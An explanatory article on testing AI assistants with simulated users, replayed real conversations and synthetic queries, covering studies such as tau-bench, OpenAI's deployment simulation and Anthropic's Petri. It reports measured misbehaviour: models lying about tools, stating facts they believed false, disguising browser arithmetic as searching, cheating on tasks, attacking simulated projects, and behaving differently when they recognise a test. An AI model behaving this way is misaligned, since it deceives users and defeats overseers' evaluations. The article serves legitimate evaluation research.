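In the Oxford trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers read 30 of the conversations in which participants asked a chatbot about a medical scenario. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. The participant later mentioned more symptoms in only seven of those 16, either unprompted or in answer to a question. The participants had a written description of the case in front of them, whereas a real patient first has to notice which symptoms matter.

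Wen and colleagues found that research agents most often answered incomplete queries without detecting that key information was missing. A simulated user that supplies every detail would never expose this weakness. In three of four conditions, answer quality fell more when agents stated an assumption than when they detected no gap, possibly because agents detect only the most serious gaps.

### Customer-service agents with real and simulated customers

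Mehri and colleagues measured only how users behave. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether unrealistic users also change an assistant's score. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, and 31 simulators play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. A task counts as a success if the company's database ends up in the expected state.

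The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate than people did. GPT-4o shows how simulated customers differed from real ones:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
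| Change approach or ask for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight, partly because of an authentication error after the person's reply. Both gave the name and ZIP code only when asked, so in this case the simulator wasn't much quicker to volunteer facts.

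Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by being cooperative and giving details early. This is plausible, but they didn't vary these behaviors separately to see which ones raised the success rate. The benchmark's scoring may also explain some of the 14-point gap. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the database check marked as failures. A person may accept a solution that differs from the script, while a simulator sticks to it, so the check could mark a conversation as a failure even when the agent served the person well.

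A lower success rate also doesn't show that a simulator is realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated test environments, treats assistants' weaker results with UserLM in the original UserLM experiments as a sign that more cooperative simulators hide assistants' faults. On τ-bench, the agent also succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and the other three specially trained simulators than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex role-playing instructions. For example, UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

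A simulator that works for one task can fail at another. Humanlm-opinion was among the three best simulators on coding in the WildChat comparison, but it scored 46.9 on an index of similarity to people that runs from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Better instructions didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and get frustrated at errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertainty, which had been close to the human level at 7%, rose to 13%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

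The choice of simulator can affect test results as much as the choice of agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on the retail tasks from τ-bench varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with tests on people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated tests overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so a single correction to the average would not fix the results. Simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English, who may be among the users a developer knows least about.

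### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

The Oxford researchers repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o in place of the 1,298 participants. They gave it the same scenarios and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep its messages short. It then consulted each of the same three chatbots ten times per scenario.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
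|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

In the trial, people without a chatbot mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, which means that at most about 48% of them named one, compared with 60.7% of the simulated patients. A team that had tested only simulated patients would have concluded that the chatbots helped people identify their condition, when real users did worse with a chatbot than without one.

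The simulated patients' scores also only weakly predicted which scenarios people would get right, and they did not predict people's success at naming conditions. For the level of care, either all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations, while people's results varied much more.

Incomplete messages explain only part of the human failures. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of their conversations with people, but many participants left it out of their final answer. A realistic simulator would therefore have to leave out symptoms and also misread or ignore good advice as often as people do. GPT-4o probably also drew on its medical knowledge despite being told not to. It and the three chatbots date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be larger or smaller with current models.

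### Simulated shoppers and an unhelpful assistant

Developers often want to test a new assistant that behaves differently from the one that produced their logs. In *ConvApparel*, Google researchers Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulators can handle such a change. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. A helpful assistant handled about 80% of the shopping tasks. The rest went to one that subtly misread requests, asked about side issues and used a deliberately weakened search.

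The researchers built three simulators from Gemini models. One had only instructions, one also saw three similar real conversations before each message, and one was trained on the real conversations. The table compares each with people by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. For example, a distance of 0.791 for the number of turns means that, for some number of turns, the share of conversations with that many or fewer differs by 79.1 percentage points between the simulator and people.

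| With the helpful assistant | Two groups of people | Instructions only | Real examples | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.033 | 0.791 | 0.343 | 0.622 |
| Words written by the user | 0.045 | 0.461 | 0.419 | 0.230 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.095 | 0.305 | 0.197 | 0.183 |

Real data helped, but all three simulators still differed from people much more than two groups of people differed from each other. The best simulator depended on the measure, so a developer interested in how long users persist might choose a different simulator from a developer interested in what users buy.

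To test the data-driven simulators with a new assistant, Meshi and colleagues gave them only conversations with the helpful assistant, then had them talk to the unhelpful one. Both became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. For acceptance, the trained simulator's distance from people was 0.015, compared with 0.201 for the instruction-only simulator. In Google's summary of the work, also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the instruction-only simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient. A developer who used it to compare the two assistants would probably underestimate how much worse the unhelpful one was.

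The researchers also trained a classifier to tell simulated conversations from human ones, and it was right 99% of the time. A simpler classifier that used only words and pairs of words reached 92%, so wording alone is enough to identify most simulated shoppers. They may still be good testers, because a simulated shopper who writes "I would prefer the burgundy pair" could reveal the same faults in an assistant as a person who writes "burgundy ones".

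### When unrealistic users still rank systems correctly

Research on search systems suggests that simulated users who seem more human don't necessarily rank systems more accurately. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compares four simulators of people using a search engine. A simulator's ability to fool a classifier had almost no correlation (0.09) with its ability to rank search systems correctly. How closely it matched the number of results real people look through was about five times as predictive. One simulator produced plausible clicks but ignored whether the results were relevant, and it ranked the systems badly.

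*AutoSim* (2026) used a simulator to rank 14 conversational search systems. About 82% of pairs were in the same order as in the ranking by assessors at NIST, the US standards agency (a Kendall's τ of 0.65). Among the six systems closest in quality, τ was 0.33 on the 2023 test and 0.87 on the 2024 test. A version of the judge with no persona ranked systems about as well as one with a persona, so the agreement seems to come from the model's ability to recognize relevant results, not from its imitation of a user.

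Simulators can therefore be useful for a first comparison of systems, especially when the systems differ greatly and the main question is whether the results are relevant. They are riskier when success depends on the user understanding the answer, as in the Oxford trial. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

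### Training on simulated users

Errors in a simulator can also carry over to an assistant that learns from it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training a separate assistant with each of several simulators and then testing the assistants with people. The benefits of training didn't carry over fully to real users. Testing each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with revealed the same kind of gap, so developers can use such tests as a warning before they recruit anyone. Meshi and Goldman say it is still an open question how realistic a simulator must be to train a good assistant.

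Simulated data can even mislead researchers about whether a training method works. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua of Stanford tried to train a model to reply to Reddit posts as people do. They ran the same reinforcement-learning method on 10,000 replies written by a language model and on about 10,000 real ones, and rewarded the model for replies similar in meaning to those in its data. The reward climbed steadily with the synthetic replies but barely moved with the real ones.

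The synthetic results alone would have made the method look successful. Wu and Khatua's explanation is that language models write alike. They measured how predictable each reply was to Qwen3-8B, an open model. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable as Qwen's own, while people's replies varied widely and were often much harder to predict. In response to one post, some people mocked the poster or analyzed why Reddit was becoming political, while the synthetic replies agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons.

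The experiment trained a simulator, not an assistant. Each reward curve measures progress on its own data, so the curves don't show how a model trained on synthetic replies would score on real ones. Wu and Khatua suggest that a few real replies could still help generate better synthetic data, but after a month of trying, they trained their own simulator on real replies instead.

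## Replaying real conversations instead of inventing prompts

A company that already runs a chatbot can test its next model by replaying real conversations instead of inventing prompts. It takes conversations people had with the current model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with how those models behaved after release.

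### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and deletes everything after each one.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. A grader model checks every reply for each tracked behavior. The share of replies with that behavior is the forecast of its rate after release.
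5. After release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as lying about using a tool. Because the same grader checks both sets of replies, a forecast can match the later rate even if the grader is wrong about both.

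The new model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation. The earlier replies come from the old model, and the replay doesn't include how the user would have responded to the new reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of the models. They left out:

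- users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in the user's history
- OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations
- the API, through which developers connect a model to their own software
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments, which the pipeline couldn't process

The sample therefore contains real conversations but isn't fully representative. It leaves out conversations in which someone uploads a blood test and asks what it means. It also leaves out Temporary Chats, where people may ask their most sensitive questions. The rates measured after release exclude the same traffic, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the method would work for those conversations.

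### Predicting whether a behavior will become more common

For their baseline, Williams and colleagues used Challenging Prompts, an existing test set that OpenAI uses in its published safety reports. If a new model failed more of these prompts than the previous model, the baseline forecast was that the behavior would become more common.

The Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, selected because earlier models misbehaved in them. The comparison therefore shows the effect of selecting real prompts for difficulty instead of sampling them at random. It doesn't show that real prompts forecast better than synthetic ones, because the researchers didn't test synthetic prompts for forecasting.

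The baseline covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which makes 27 cases over three model launches. The table shows how often each method predicted the right direction. The last row is calculated from the published results for each case.

| Cases | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
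| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Three of the baseline's six errors on large changes were in the extremism category. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the baseline predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose or fell. This is a weakness of a small, fixed test set, but it also means the gap between 92% and 54% depends heavily on one category.

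Prompts chosen because older models failed them can show whether a new model has fixed those failures. They are less useful for finding failures in conversations that older models handled well, and progress on them may not carry over to ordinary traffic. For example, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate of helping with violent crimes fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies, but the failure rate on the matching Challenging Prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9%.

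### Forecasts compared with assuming no change

A behavior's rate is harder to forecast than whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if a behavior's real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Most rates don't change much from one model to the next, so a developer could also forecast fairly well by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation beat this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better. The score measures how surprising the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were right, and it gives common behaviors more weight.

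The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crimes | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, whereas a forecast of no change would have missed a threefold rise. But the forecasts for false facts and calculator hacking were bad enough to cancel that advantage in the average.

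In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three. The behavior is also the best evidence that the audit in step 3 works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running the audit on simulated conversations for that model.

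Deployment simulation did better on larger changes, which matter more. It beat the assumption of no change on eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only three of the other nine. Like the 92%, these figures describe cases that a developer can identify only after release, when it's known which rates changed.

The comparison with Challenging Prompts on rates is also less certain than it first seemed. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved their pipeline and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in their baseline calculation. Correcting it reduced the simulation's wins from eight of nine categories to six, and they no longer treat the result as confirmatory.

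### Errors from the prompts and errors from the test environment

A forecast can be wrong because people write different things to the new model, or because the test environment differs from the real product, for instance in how the browser tool works. To separate these errors, the researchers also replayed real GPT-5.4 conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the prompts are then the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate of misbehavior comes from the environment or from chance.

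They then compared that result with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations. In this case the model and the environment are the same, so the difference comes from the prompts. The total error is the product of the two:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{replay of old conversations}}{\text{replay of new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{replay of new conversations}}{\text{real rate}}$$

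Suppose, using invented numbers, that the real rate is 30 per 100,000, replaying the new conversations gives 10, and replaying the old ones gives 15. The old prompts raise the forecast by a factor of 1.5 and the environment lowers it by a factor of 3, so the forecast is half the real rate, and the first error partly hides the second.

The largest errors came mostly from differences between the environment and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since corrected.

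The result is encouraging for the use of real prompts, because messages written to one model predicted well how the next would behave. It may not hold when a launch changes what people use the product for. The researchers also found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, and they suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those periods may explain some of the variation.

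This result means that a team testing with synthetic queries can get the wrong failure rate even if the queries are perfect. If a health assistant uses a live database of medicines but the test uses an old copy, better queries won't correct for the difference.

Replaying conversations also requires a product that people already use, and it misses rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so developers still need invented or selected prompts to test for rare, severe failures.

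### Replaying tasks that use tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chats. An agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and those files and services have usually changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees by showing a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asking it to pick the real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the model simulating the tools had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

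OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks produced 34 flags for serious misbehavior by Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 by Sol (0.135%). Both models received the same tasks, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate. OpenAI's employees may ask for different things than its customers do, and OpenAI does not treat the figures as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

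### How often a model can recognize a test

Real conversations have another advantage, which is that they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or detectable, that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways on real traffic, replayed traffic and six groups of traditional tests, with GPT-5.2 as the model under test throughout:

| | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional tests |
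|---|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the run an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.89–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.80% |
| The model's reasoning discusses oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.03% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the whole run and classified it as real use or an evaluation. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

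The detector's answers show that a model can recognize a test when asked, but not that it thinks about being tested while it works. The detector labeled 99.93% of runs on AIME, a mathematics competition, as evaluations, but the model's reasoning discussed oversight or grading in only 1.46% of them.

The traditional tests were mathematics and research questions, programming tasks, and scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior from a model. None used everyday queries written from attribute combinations, so the 98.9% figure doesn't measure how recognizable such queries are. They would lack the exam format, but a model could still recognize them by their wording. A classifier trained on labeled examples identified most of Google's simulated shoppers by wording alone, though a model under test has not had that training.

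Replayed conversations can also be recognizable as tests. In the replay of coding tasks described above, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original runs, so some of the difference may come from differences between models rather than from the replay. OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. That is close to chance, but Astra may detect signs that its predecessor misses.

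### Why a recognizable prompt can distort the result

A synthetic query can have the right topic, role and information completeness and still give a misleading result if the model behaves differently in tests than it does with real users. Reweighting doesn't help, because the error affects queries of every kind.

In this example with invented numbers, two models answer the same questions about medicines. Model A is more careful when it classifies a query as a test, and Model B always behaves the same. Both classify 5% of real queries and 99% of test queries as tests.

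| | Unsafe answers if it recognizes a test | Unsafe answers otherwise | Unsafe answers in real use | Unsafe answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Model B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The test makes A look nearly four times as safe as it is and ranks it above B. The topic shares match perfectly, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse, because it may be careless if it treats the environment as a toy with nothing real at stake. In tests reported in the GPT-6 Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked simulated software projects, and that its reasoning often addressed whether the environment was simulated. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

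For the coding replay, OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor after removing the runs in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks, so stated awareness doesn't explain its better result. This check is only partial, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

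Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could instead use WildChat, the public collection also used in the comparison of user simulators. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior in these replies with the rates in ChatGPT's real traffic.

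There were good reasons to expect replaying real conversations to fail. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and the users had agreed to publish what they wrote. About 67% of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Even so, the average error was only about threefold. In a direct comparison on three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Individual forecasts could be much further off. A margin of error that covers 95% of them has to be about 11-fold in either direction.

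Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader tell deception from an honest mistake. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on eight mostly deceptive behaviors from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Six of those eight behaviors are closely tied to agents, including lying about tools and promising to keep working in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors on these six were about 37 times as large as on the other behaviors. A few extreme errors probably explain that figure, because the average for all eight couldn't be 3.6-fold if errors of that size were typical. Still, it makes sense that old chats with few tools would be a poor guide to how a model uses tools. They still had some use here, since GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often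 on WildChat as in real use.

WildChat was only moderately good at comparing similar models. For a given behavior, it correctly predicted which of two GPT-5-series models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody outside the other AI companies can check whether it works as well for their models. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it might be a better guide to OpenAI's models than to others.

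### How Petri invents its scenarios

Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models without real conversations. It starts from seed instructions, each describing a situation that might lead a model to misbehave. In one, the model receives private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.

A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a full scenario. It can write the instructions for the model under test, send messages as the user, and invent tools and their outputs. If a line of questioning produces nothing useful, it can rewind the conversation and try something else. Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviors such as deception or helping with misuse.

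Like an attribute combination, a seed fixes the main features of a case and leaves a model to fill in the details. The set of seeds is meant to cover possible failures rather than to match how people use chatbots. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) notes that a model's score for a behavior depends on how many seeds could provoke it, a number that is "largely arbitrary", so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

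Doubling the number of seeds about deception would raise every model's overall deception score without making any model more deceptive. It would change the models' ranking only if they had different weaknesses, as the two versions of the health assistant did.

The scenarios can also be recognizable as tests, which Anthropic has tried to fix in two ways. A classifier now checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a rewrite if the move seems implausible, and the researchers rewrote seeds that contained obvious signs of a test. Together, these changes reduced stated evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

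Some signs of a test have to stay because they are part of what the test measures. A model that suddenly receives unusual authority and secret information may suspect a test, however natural the wording is. Hiding the temptations better also made some models overlook them, so the scenario no longer tested how those models would respond.

More realistic scenarios don't always change how models behave. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) supplied Petri's auditor with instructions, tools and code from real deployments. The share of comparisons in which the audit passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This could mean that models' awareness of being tested mattered little here, or that the improved audits were still too recognizable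 as tests to show its effect.

### Two rankings that agree

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by having them reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without being given a list of behaviors to look for.

The researchers compared the resulting ranking with Petri scores published in Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Eleven models appeared in both, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order. Some points in Leike's chart had no labels, so the researchers inferred the models from their release dates.

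The agreement is surprising because the prompts are so different. WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats, while Petri puts models into long, invented situations with high stakes. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right:

- Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency to behave safely, which also determines what a model does when the stakes are high.
- Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or agreeing to requests too readily. In that case both methods measure general quality, and the agreement reveals little about rare, serious failures.

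The models' ages may also contribute. Newer models tend to do better on both measures, so a list of the 11 models by release date might correlate well with each ranking. A stricter test would compare models released at about the same time.

Another concern is that an OpenAI model graded replies from OpenAI models, among others. The judge wasn't told which model had written each reply, but it may give higher scores to replies that follow the policies it learned, which Sheahan and Carroll compare to "marking its own homework". Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. Using judges from several companies, as Anthropic did for Petri 2.0, would be a better check.

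### Ranking models and estimating rates

Even a perfect correlation between two rankings would not show that either set of prompts gives the right failure rates. If a test measures failure rates of 10%, 20% and 30% for three models and the real rates are 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.03%, the rankings match, but the test's rates are all 1,000 times too high.

OpenAI's figures for harassment come close to this. The table combines results that Williams and colleagues give for four models.

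| Model | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Harassment in real replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 0.032% | about 750 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.4% | 0.070% | about 420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 0.056% | about 340 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 0.063% | about 330 |

The prompts put the last three models in the right order, but they rank GPT-5 third even though it had the lowest real rate. All the failure rates are hundreds of times too high, as expected, since OpenAI selected the prompts for difficulty. The ratio of the measured rate to the real rate also varies between models, so a developer can't get the real rate by dividing by a constant.

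Williams and colleagues also tried a more flexible conversion. For each category, they fitted a curve to the Challenging Prompts scores and real rates of the three earlier models, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's real rate from its score. For harassment, this gave 47.6 per 100,000 replies, closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the 36.5 from deployment simulation. For nonviolent crimes, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts, and the conversion gave 0.7, compared with a real rate of 11.4. The method also needs real rates from earlier models, which a team with only synthetic queries doesn't have.

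A ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two models. But the company also needs the real failure rate to decide whether the better model is safe enough to release, or how many people to hire to handle complaints. At GPT-5.4's real rate, a billion replies would contain about 630,000 cases of harassment. Using its 21% failure rate on Challenging Prompts instead would give an estimate of 210 million.

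## How to check generated queries against real ones and correct them

A team that needs a failure rate, and not only a ranking, has to find out how its generated queries differ from real ones. Suppose the health assistant has been live for a month, and its developers want to check the 1,000 queries they generated before launch. They can work in this order:

1. State whose queries the set should represent, and from what period.
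2. Obtain a sample of real queries and write down its biases.
3. Fix the categories, then label both sets.
4. Compare length, topic, completeness and the share of unanswerable requests, first separately and then in combination.
5. Train a classifier to tell real queries from synthetic ones.
6. Repeat the comparisons between two samples of real queries.
7. Check by hand whether the synthetic queries match their attribute combinations.
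8. Test whether the remaining differences would change the decision.

### Choosing the population and the period

Real users differ a lot from one another, so "our users" is too vague a target. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses a framework called LENS to compare sets of real prompts from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. One of its measures, MAUVE, compares embeddings and ranges from near 0 for sets with little in common to 1 for sets with the same mix of prompts.

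| Two sets of real prompts | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later prompts | 0.54 |
| Different cities or states | 0.05 |

The user groups differed in when people first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. The prompts all date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the similarity between two sets fell as the time between them grew. In the pairs the researchers read, later prompts tended to be longer and to include more instructions about format. The regional figure may partly reflect language, since the researchers meant to include only English prompts but one of the Paris examples is in French.

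These changes also affect training. Seegmiller and Preum found that models trained on older prompts lost 44% and won 37% of comparisons with models trained on data up to the test month.

A useful target is specific, such as "first messages from adults in the UK to the health assistant in October 2026", and states whether to count messages or people. A random sample of messages gives frequent users more weight, so it can be used to estimate how many answers are bad but not how many people get a bad answer.

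### Sampling and labeling real queries

Real samples have gaps too. For *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) searched public chat logs for prompts on six political topics and found only four about the conflict between the US, Israel and Iran, because most of the logs predate it. Of the 150 prompts about immigration, nine asked for help with writing. Chalkidis used the real prompts to judge realism but did not treat their proportions as typical of real traffic. The health assistant's developers should likewise note who opted out of logging, which messages their privacy filter removed and whether a news story drove people to the product that month.

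A few hundred queries are enough for a first check. With 200 labeled queries, the margin of error is about seven percentage points for a share near 50% and three points for a share near 5%.

Developers should settle on the categories before they label the synthetic set. Otherwise, they may adjust the definitions until the synthetic and real sets agree. They should test the categories on real queries first, because the generator wrote its queries to fit the categories and users didn't. When Chalkidis had people label the purpose of each prompt as writing help, information or opinion, their labels scored 0.82 out of 1 on generated prompts and 0.49 on real ones.

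One way to avoid this problem is to draft the categories using a separate batch of real queries, include an "unclear" option, and have two people label the same 50 queries. Once they mostly agree, they can label the real and synthetic queries in one shuffled list that hides where each came from.

Developers should start with the simplest comparisons, which are length and opening words. They should compare the whole distribution of lengths, since the Danish encyclopedia's keyword queries had nearly the right average length but almost no one-word queries. Among the search queries that Rahmani and colleagues analyzed, 7.4% of the real ones began with "what", compared with 3.75% of the synthetic ones. Completeness takes more work to compare, because someone with medical training has to decide whether a missing fact would change the answer. The share of unanswerable requests should include those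 that depend on live data or on records the assistant can't see.

The developers then check combinations, such as role with completeness. With 200 queries and 27 combinations, each combination contains about seven queries on average, so the developers may have to merge some combinations.

### Training a classifier to find differences

A list of categories can reveal only the differences that someone thought to list, but a classifier can find others. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the method. The developer mixes equal numbers of real and synthetic examples and sets some aside, trains a classifier on the rest to tell real from synthetic, and measures its accuracy on the examples set aside. If both kinds come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%.

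If generated and real queries were the same, the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell them apart would vary around 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the number of held-out examples. With 200 examples this is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 56% would be unlikely.

A classifier can score near 50% even when the generated and real queries differ. The test set may be too small. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula implies that a test with 200 examples would detect the difference only about 41% of the time, and a test with 1,000 examples about 94% of the time. The classifier may also be too simple or have had too little training data.

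High classifier accuracy shows that the generated and real queries differ, but not that the difference matters. On equal numbers of generated and real Autotrader searches, a rule that looked only for operator words such as "under" would be right 86.5% of the time, because those words are much more common in the generated searches. Operator words matter to a parser. But a classifier could do just as well by detecting a period that the generator puts at the end of every query, and that period probably makes no difference to the system under test.

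Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the examples the classifier is most confident about and the features it relies on. The developers can then remove a suspicious cue from both sets and retrain the classifier. If accuracy falls from 95% to 55% after they remove punctuation and capitalization, the classifier relied mostly on them. If it stays at 90%, the developers should look for other cues. They can also train a classifier on the labels alone to see how much of the difference comes from the mix of topics, roles and completeness.

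To find out whether a cue affects the system, the developers can rewrite 50 synthetic queries without it and compare the scores.

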